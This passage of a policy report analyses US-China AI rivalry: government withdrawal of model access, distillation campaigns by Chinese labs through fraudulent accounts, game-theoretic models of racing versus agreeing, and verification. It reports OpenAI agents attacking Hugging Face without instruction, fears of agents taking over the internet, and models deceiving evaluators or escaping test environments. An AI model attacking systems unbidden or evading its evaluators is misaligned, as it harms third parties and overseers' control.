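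Concern about China may still have influenced the decision. Nolan relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's method. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access with it. Anthropic already barred users in China, so an order against Chinese users alone would have added little to the existing rules. Anyone who had evaded that ban with a false identity could also have posed as an American, so the only sure way to stop them was to switch the model off for everyone.

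Some critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection to that dispute. Axios reports that OpenAI also had to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of officials' concerns, which makes a grudge less likely to be the full explanation. An administration official said that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

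The restrictions may also have partly reflected a wish to stay ahead of allies. "We are leading everybody by a lot," Trump told Axios when discussing them, and he criticised Europe's record in business. Such a wish could help explain why Britain got no exemption, though no official gave it as a reason.

The legal basis for the order was weak in places. Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a provider exports anything when it answers a prompt. US rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code, and BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside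 its rules. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power raises much the same question. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear.

The Commerce Department can still withdraw access again, according to Axios. This power affects how much companies will tell governments and how far allies can rely on American models. A day after Amazon reported a flaw, a competing product went offline worldwide. In Nolan's report, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could make laboratories less open with the government about their models. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly promised US agencies earlier access to new models and prompt notice of serious ways to bypass its safeguards.

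### Distillation

The US Commerce Department could argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer of technology because a user can distil the model by training another one on its answers. These answers are more useful for training than ordinary web text because the user chooses the prompts, and so gets worked solutions to exactly the tasks the second model should learn.

A developer can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades as the reward in further training. Many providers hide the reasoning a model produces before it answers, so some distillers ask the model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. The copying is never complete, because the weaker model improves mainly on the kinds of task that the prompts cover. Its developer also still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it.

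Laboratories often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distil their models through false accounts and against the terms of service. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions. That month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused organisations, most of them Chinese, of copying American models on an industrial scale.

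On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency formally accused six Chinese companies. The table compares Anthropic's counts with the agencies' claims, as summarised in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count in February | What the US agencies alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
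| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and reinforcement learning data |
| Alibaba | No figure | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for its Qwen models |
| StepFun | No figure | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
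| Z.AI | No figure | Billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

Anthropic later gave the US Senate a larger figure for operators linked to Alibaba, 28.8 million conversations, according to a summary on ComplianceHub.Wiki.

The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, and that the campaigns had probably taken place "with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation "groundless". A spokesman for its embassy in Washington described the accusation as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

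Outsiders can't check the figures, which come from American companies and agencies. One of those companies, Anthropic, also campaigns for chip controls. It says that it traced the accounts with high confidence, using internet addresses, payment patterns and request details, and that other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. The September advisory supports these claims, though the agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' records.

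If the counts are roughly right, the volume is large enough to be useful for training. According to DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model, training much smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning, made them reason far better. MiniMax allegedly collected 16 times as many. Detection is probably difficult because the 16 million alleged exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer might reach alone.

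The volume of copied answers doesn't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers, which nobody outside the companies can do. Amodei's later remarks fit poorly with the agencies' strongest claim. He said distillation was not a serious commercial threat to Anthropic and that he worried more about other models acquiring dangerous abilities without the safeguards, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026).

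Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a laboratory needs chips to copy another model's answers on a large scale. That is partly true, but the copied answers also weaken the controls by letting a laboratory achieve more with the chips it has.

One of the agencies' recommendations could make foreign testing of American models less reliable. They suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, but inform legitimate researchers. Like distillers, safety testers send thousands of similar prompts, often through automated accounts. A Chinese institute that tested an American model this way couldn't be sure it was seeing the model's real behaviour unless the provider recognised the institute as legitimate and the institute believed the provider's assurance.

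### The companies' own bans

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It cites national security and, according to The Hacker News (2026), "legal, regulatory, and security risks". In September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by organisations in countries where it doesn't offer its products. OpenAI has blocked developers in China from connecting software to its models since July 2024.

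Anthropic's ban based on ownership resembles the US rule on chip sales to companies with a Chinese parent, but Anthropic has to enforce it on customers it never meets. Proxy services buy access in bulk and resell it. Anthropic found one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. The ban is therefore more likely to cut off a Chinese-owned shop in Singapore that gives its real name than a laboratory that hides its identity.

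Tighter checks can help. Anthropic now looks more closely at education, research and start-up accounts, which distillers abused most. The US government could also require every user to prove their identity. Honest users everywhere would then have to hand over documents, though, and a determined laboratory could still pay a real person to open an account.

### Publishing the weights

Several Chinese laboratories, by contrast, let anyone download their models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead and that publishing helps it attract talented people. The laboratories also have commercial reasons to do this. A European bank that refuses to send its data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. The bank's machines then do the computing, which helps a developer that is short of chips. Free weights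 also force American companies to compete on price.

By releasing their models openly, the Chinese laboratories give up control of them and the chance to charge everyone who uses them. Kratsios disputes that the policy is generous. He wrote that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" derived from malicious copying, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

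Publishing a model's weights makes it much easier to monitor what the model can do, because any government can then test it as thoroughly as it likes without the developer's permission or knowledge. Anthropic could test Kimi K2.7 with the Amazon prompts, but Moonshot had no lawful way to try them on Fable 5. However, the weights don't reveal how much computing power the developer used or whether it is keeping a stronger model to itself.

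Restricting access to a model can work only until a model that anyone can download has the same capabilities. Until then, it can give defenders time. Some organisations in Anthropic's early programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic hasn't said how serious the flaws were or how many have been repaired, so the benefit is uncertain. Repairs to widely used software such as Firefox also protect people in countries without access to the model, including China.

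Allies outside the programme get less time to prepare before rivals catch up. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public five months after the launch of Mythos Preview. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by an average of about seven months on general tests. At that lag, European defenders would have had about two months left before rivals caught up. The lag in finding software flaws could be longer or shorter, and Europe had OpenAI's security model in the meantime. Still, a restriction meant to help defenders works badly if allied defenders wait almost as long as everyone else.

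### What allies have built

In response to the events of June, Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United Arab Emirates asked for a say in the controls, with a senior official telling Axios that trusted partners should help design them.

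The largest European plan came before the directive. On 3 June the Commission proposed a package of laws and targets aiming for about €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. It also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. According to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the Commission hadn't decided how to pay for this. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

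Private money has so far done more. Mistral, the French company closest to being a European frontier laboratory, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML. In June 2026 it was reportedly in talks to raise another $3.5 billion. Its models still trail the American ones. Swiss public universities released an open model, Apertus, in 2025, but it was far smaller than the leading systems. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, thinks Europe would do better to concentrate on smaller, efficient models than to pay to compete over a few percentage points of performance.

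A country that wants a domestic model quickly can start from published weights, and many of the best are Chinese. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Nobody can switch that model off from abroad, but Singapore still depends on Alibaba, or another laboratory that publishes weights, to release a better base model.

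## When a state would rather race than agree

Withholding chips and models may slow a rival down, but both sides keep racing. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could also reduce dangers they share, such as losing control of a powerful system. Cheating is the usual worry about such an agreement, but a state might refuse to sign even if it could check its rival's compliance perfectly, because it expects to gain more from racing.

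### The choice in numbers

Suppose states A and B are each trying to be the first to build a powerful AI system. The winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. If they race, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 200 and neither gets the prize. If they agree to go slowly, the chance falls to 2 per cent and they split the prize equally. These numbers are illustrative.

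If A believes it would win a race that avoids catastrophe with probability *q*, it can expect:

- from racing: 0.9 × 100*q* − 0.1 × 200 = 90*q* − 20
- from agreement: 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 200 = 45

A prefers racing when *q* is above about 0.72. If it thinks the race is even, it expects only 25 from racing, so it should agree. If it is 90 per cent sure of winning, it expects 61 and should refuse.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

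| Assumption | A's payoff from racing | A's payoff from agreement | A races if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90*q* − 20 | 45 | 0.72 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 95*q* − 10 | 45 | 0.58 |
| Racing carries a 20% risk | 80*q* − 40 | 45 | A never races |
| Agreement lowers the risk only to 8% | 90*q* − 20 | 30 | 0.56 |
| The prize is worth 400 | 360*q* − 20 | 192 | 0.59 |
| The loser of the race also loses 50 | 135*q* − 65 | 45 | 0.81 |

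A larger prize makes racing more attractive because the catastrophe matters less by comparison. A high risk of catastrophe favours agreement only if the agreement would reduce that risk. Here, fear of losing makes A keener to agree, because an agreement that both sides keep removes the possibility of losing. Governments often give this fear as a reason to race, and it becomes one when A doubts that B will hold back.

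A confident state may still accept an unequal split. If A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it expects 52 from racing and won't settle for half the prize. But if B accepts that its chance is only 20 per cent, it expects −2. A split of 60 to 40 gives A 54.8 and B 35.2, so both do better than they would by racing.

Overconfidence on both sides is harder to deal with. If each state thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each wants at least 53 per cent of the prize, and no split can satisfy both. With these numbers, agreement is impossible whenever the two states' estimates of their own chances add up to more than about 144 per cent.

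Some prizes may also be impossible to split. Two states can share the revenue from AI, but only one can have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called in 2014 a "decisive strategic advantage". His definition, quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, is enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". To reach an agreement, a state that sees AI this way would have to accept that neither side gets the main prize.

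Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, draws on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling to describe a similar choice over nuclear weapons. States weigh the shared benefits of cooperation against their wish for the best possible terms. Weisiger thinks the great powers showed little interest in arms control because their leaders didn't expect serious consequences from failing to agree. A government that seems eager for an agreement may also encourage the other side to demand political concessions in return.

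### A bargain that might not last

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both would be better off settling. One reason he gave is that each side knows more about its own strength than the other does and has an incentive to exaggerate it. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when a state can't bind itself to keep a promise after its position improves.

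Suppose state A has an 80 per cent chance of winning today but expects the race to be even in two years, because state B is building up its chip industry. A would accept 60 per cent of the prize now if it could be sure of keeping it. But in two years B could threaten to leave the agreement unless it got half, which would reduce A's payoff to 45. That is less than the 52 A expects from racing today, so A races. B would gladly promise never to reopen the terms, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Perfect monitoring doesn't help, since B could obey every rule until it withdrew.

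The United States may worry that China will use a slowdown to build its own chips and then leave the agreement, while China may worry that the United States will use its lead to gain an advantage China can never reverse. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently second.

A large American lead could also make conflict more likely. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or American interests if they thought US companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Bauschard writes that China might see the lead as a "closing window".

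One response is to tie both states' positions in the race to a single project. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, a commentary that LawAI republished, point out that a promise to share frontier models isn't credible, because either country could secretly keep a better one. They propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one and making the result the best in the world. Neither country would fall behind as long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead. But each government would have to hand over technology it now tries to keep from the other, and still trust that no secret national laboratory was overtaking the joint one.

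### What rivals know about each other

The calculation above treats the risk of racing as fixed, but it depends on how much safety each side gives up to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system, and the result depends on these quantities:

- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more compared with risk-taking.
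- *s* is the level of safety that the team chooses, from 0 to 1.
- *e* is enmity, also from 0 to 1. At *e* = 1, a team minds a rival's victory as much as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, where *c* is its capability and *s* is its level of care, so greater care makes a team less likely to finish first. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and 0 if there is a disaster. In the report's model, more teams and more enmity can raise the danger and, surprisingly, so can information.

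Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so winning would bring it no more than that. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in front, which is the smaller of Δ/*e* and 1. If the teams are almost level, Δ is tiny and the leader gives up nearly all its safety.

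If each team knows only its own capability, both do best by choosing *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*). Set *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 1, and give the leader a capability of 0.8. The model then gives these chances of disaster:

| Rival's capability | Each team knows only its own capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 47% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 0% |

Disclosure makes a race much more dangerous when the two teams are close in capability, but safe when one is far ahead. Across all the capabilities the teams might have, it lowers the average risk from 56 to 42 per cent. But when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2, it raises the average risk from 33 to 42 per cent.

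In both examples, the teams would choose complete safety if neither knew even its own capability. That case has little bearing on states, which know roughly what their own laboratories can do. The practical question is what happens when they also learn about their rival's capability.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, builds on this work with a model in which races differ in decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a team's chance of victory. In this model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Rivals may cut back on safety if they learn that they are close, and become more careful if they learn that they are far apart.

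Neither model lets the competitors reach a binding agreement, and allowing one could change the effect of disclosure. If A and B each think they have a 75 per cent chance of winning, no split of the prize satisfies both. If they learn that the race is even, each expects 25 from racing and prefers the 45 it would get from an agreement. Learning that they are evenly matched makes an uncontrolled race more dangerous, but it can also make an agreement possible. Closely matched rivals would do better to exchange such information as part of an agreement on limits than to publish it while they are still racing.

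### The case against limits

Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). On that view, states can't divide the winner's share, and slowing down even slightly could do a state great harm.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons why China might want limits on AI. They expect China to cheat while American law holds US companies to the rules. They also say China knows it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. They conclude that the United States should deny China the technology and develop its own as quickly as possible.

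Most of this argument depends on the risk of cheating. If the United States and China were both certain to comply, the effect on the American lead would depend on the kind of limit. If they agreed never to build models above a certain level, the United States would reach the ceiling first, China would reach it some months later, and the lead would disappear. If they agreed instead to slow their rate of progress equally, the United States could stay ahead.

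Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that America's control over key inputs, such as chips and chipmaking tools, has a half-life of five to ten years. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this claim. If the estimates are right, the United States has more room to slow down than the article's conclusion suggests. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably reply that the controls already leak, and they give examples of smuggled chips and Chinese use of American cloud services.

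Chatham House, a London think tank, is similarly pessimistic, but for a different reason. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it sees no need for an international agreement that constrains them. China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training. Both governments also think that winning the race to AGI could bring an advantage no rival could match.

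### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. According to Fortune (2026), the statement said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

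The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signatories believed no company or country could slow the field alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone slowed down. Reliable checks would solve much of this assurance problem if every laboratory wanted a joint slowdown, but they wouldn't persuade a laboratory or state that expected to win the race and preferred to keep going.

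The Institute for Progress (IFP) turned the letter's request into a conditional proposal. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous, and encourage companies to move resources elsewhere if a threshold was crossed. This could be easier to accept than an immediate slowdown, since a state that doubted the danger would expect never to reach the threshold.

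In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that without very strong evidence of danger, the United States and China would both rationally keep developing a technology with so much economic and military value. He also accepted that China could jump ahead if the United States slowed down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger is now clear enough to justify slowing down, for two reasons. AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors (recursive self-improvement), and a group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

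He proposes that companies give independent evaluators the same continuing access as employees. He also proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed with the need to slow down.

Amodei says he saw little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now thinks slowing down would reduce the risk, because researchers can study how powerful models actually go wrong.

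According to Bauschard, Amodei also argues in the essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to protect that lead with restrictions on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against distillation and model theft.

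A state that is ahead of China can use some of its lead to slow down without China's agreement. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 52 from racing, and could cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent by slowing down alone. Its expected payoff would then be 94*q* − 12, where *q* is its new chance of winning. This is better than 52 as long as *q* stays above about 68 per cent. But slowing down alone reduces only the risk from the leader's own work, so it will help less if much of the danger comes from the other side's laboratories.

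Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) described a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and proposed laws including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

### Beijing's reply

China's official response was less clear than the headlines suggested. On 14 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the calls to slow down and Amodei's warning of a Chinese lead. The spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst who spoke to The Indian Express, reads the reply as an objection to how Amodei described China and doesn't think it settles China's position on any particular way of slowing down.

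State media were harsher, with the Global Times calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the phrase to Xi but gives no source, and CoinGape's account fits better with the ministry's milder reply. Xiao Qian, an academic at Tsinghua University, suggested that the motive was commercial competition from cheap Chinese open-weight models.

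Beijing has an obvious reason to distrust the proposal. The United States would slow down only by the length of its lead and would try to stop China from catching up, so China would have to accept second place. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors. Neither point shows that Amodei is wrong about the danger, and Chinese officials recognise some of the same risks. Zhao says that a Chinese technical committee's latest AI safety framework covers recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators, and models that break out of test environments. However, the framework is guidance and does not require anyone to slow down.

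### Whether shared danger is enough

Some writers think these common fears could support an agreement despite the rivalry. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that an AI system that escaped control would harm countries outside Amodei's proposed coalition as much as its members. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, suggests that rivals may agree more easily on what they all could lose than on what each should gain.

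The danger of a catastrophe can bring states to negotiate, but how close they come to agreeing depends on how large the risk is. In the calculation, a state certain to win the race refuses an equal split until racing carries about an 18 per cent risk of catastrophe. Below that, the stronger side may want better terms, even if it sincerely fears a catastrophe.

Advocates of a pause don't necessarily want the United States to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI as saying it is mainly asking for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. The objection that China would continue while America stopped therefore doesn't apply to much of what they propose, though enforcing such a treaty would still be a problem.

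### How long the lead would last

Estimates of the current American lead are fairly close, but estimates of what would happen to it if American companies slowed down differ more. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind, or 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American work. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation lets China recover half of that.

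If this is right, slowing AI development in the United States would also slow it in China, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer advances to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same argument. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between the two countries' best models might hardly change.

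A cut in American compute would shorten the lead more. If 13 months corresponds to a factor of 16 in compute, which is four doublings, each halving takes about three months off the lead. If China learned as much from copying as before, halving American laboratories' compute would reduce a lead of six and a half months to a little over three, and cutting their compute to a quarter would eliminate the lead.

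These results depend heavily on the estimates used. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI compute, but that one leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. By the method above, a factor of 3.5 would give a lead of about six months, which copying alone might cancel.

Parrack is nevertheless optimistic that the United States can slow down without falling behind. He estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of an equally capable rival would do research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could use some of its compute for safety and still keep up. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies for its companies and armed forces. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips in one project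 while American companies kept theirs apart. His argument also depends on export controls continuing to work for several years.

The value of a lead is also disputed. Anthropic's May 2026 paper on the rivalry argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI, and warns that authoritarian governments could use AI to entrench their power. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* replies that people in the field have been predicting since at least 2017 that AGI would arrive within two years. It also questions Anthropic's assumption that armies and economies would absorb the new technology almost immediately.

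Bauschard similarly argues that even with a better model, a military needs factories, minerals, energy and trained people to produce drones, and that China could have more of these while its models lagged. He also sees a tension between Amodei's fear that advanced AI will escape human control and his assumption that it would obey China if used against democracies. Both could happen, since a system might follow orders for years before control failed. But if control is likely to fail early, winning the race is worth much less.

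### How large the shared risk is

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The events of 2026 show that AI agents can attack computer systems that nobody told them to attack, and Parrack notes that OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about possible misbehaviour by its agents. This is good evidence of a safety problem, but we can't tell from it whether the chance of a disaster that outweighs the gains from winning the race is 1 per cent or 20, or how much of the danger a slowdown would remove.

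Some believe only a crisis will change governments' minds. Chatham House thinks lasting international rules may come only when the political harm from doing nothing clearly outweighs the drawbacks of cooperating. Weisiger recalls that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to convince leaders of the danger of nuclear war. He doubts that less visible scares had much effect, including one in 1983, when Moscow misread Able Archer, a routine NATO exercise, as a sign of imminent attack.

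The Hugging Face attack may be closer to the second kind of event. It caused little economic damage and hurt nobody. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, but Trump rejected one soon afterwards. The United States and China then agreed to open a dialogue, which committed neither country to slowing down.

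## Why monitoring that reassures can also expose

Two rival states may both prefer a limit on AI to a race, yet fail to agree on one because each fears the other will cheat. A state that meant to comply could settle that doubt by letting its rival inspect it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom do this because inspectors who can see whether a state is keeping to a limit can usually see other things too, including weaknesses the inspecting state could exploit in a later conflict. They call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), lists it first among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

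### The model

State A worries that state B will arm. The two are also in dispute over something both want, such as territory, and A can offer B a share of it. They deal with each other in repeated rounds:

1. A makes an offer or takes a costly step against B, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
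3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on arming. An attempt may succeed or fail, and everyone can see a success.
4. If an attempt fails, A may still detect it. A closed B leaves A to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. An open B is easier to catch.

When a state opens up to monitoring, it also changes what each side could expect from a conflict. Its rival may learn where to strike, or which of the state's forces are weak.

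Without a deal, B arms, because an armed B can demand better offers. A then fights, arms in response or puts up with it. All of these waste resources, so both states could gain if B agreed not to arm and A rewarded it for complying. Any such deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** A must be likely enough to catch B that B would lose more by cheating than it could expect to gain.
- **Security:** monitoring must not improve A's prospects in a conflict so much that A would rather break the deal and use what it has learned.

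These requirements can clash, as in the following example. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 1 in each round, or 10 in total if each round counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. A would expect to get 5 from a conflict, and B would expect 3. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. Success would raise B's expected payoff from a conflict to 6.

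On these numbers B arms if there is no deal, and A puts up with it. A deal would save the cost of B's attempts, which comes to about 0.526 over time. If *τ* is A's chance of detecting an unsuccessful attempt, B will comply as long as:

0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*) × 0.526 ≥ 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.1

The left side is the most A can offer B for complying, multiplied by the chance that B loses this reward if it cheats. The right side is what B can expect to gain from an attempt, minus its cost. B complies if *τ* is at least 29 per cent. If an armed B could expect 7 from a conflict instead of 6, *τ* would have to be about 50 per cent, so a more valuable violation requires closer monitoring.

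The security requirement limits how far monitoring can raise A's expected value from conflict. With the original numbers, no terms can satisfy both states if that value rises above about 6.8. A deal is possible if inspections that give a 30 per cent chance of detection raise it from 5 to 6. But if A needs inspections that raise it to 6.9 just to reach 29 per cent, and B's own prospects stay the same, no deal is possible. Lighter inspections wouldn't deter B, and heavier ones would make conflict even more tempting to A.

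If inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however much B wanted to cheat. It wouldn't require trust or perfect detection. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman also point out that B stays closed to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A already expects. So a state that turns inspectors away may have no violation to hide.

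The model assumes that rounds are short enough for A to respond before B has armed very far, which may not be true of AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a pause on AI development in which the leading state stays paused until it has detected a secret advance and restarted its own work. If the follower could close the gap in six months, but detection takes four months and restarting takes three, the leader loses its lead even though the monitoring worked. A state in that position needs to catch cheating early as well as reliably, which may mean asking for more intrusive access.

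### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, including the years after the 1991 Gulf War, when United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

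American intelligence couldn't establish from outside whether Iraq still had weapons programmes, because Iraq had hidden much of its earlier weapons work. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to conceal a weapons programme. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. That access could also expose him to the United States, which was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all of Iraq's obstruction took place at sites like the palaces and security offices.

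This is good evidence that fear of exposure lay behind Iraq's refusals. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off, the two countries would have avoided war. That is harder to show, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have let him stay in power in return for disarming. The case also differs from the model, in which A knows how much monitoring would harm B. Senior American officials largely didn't know this about Iraq, and they took its refusals as a sign that it had weapons.

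Between the world wars, the great powers signed naval treaties in Washington (1922) and London (1930) that limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to military ones, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers.

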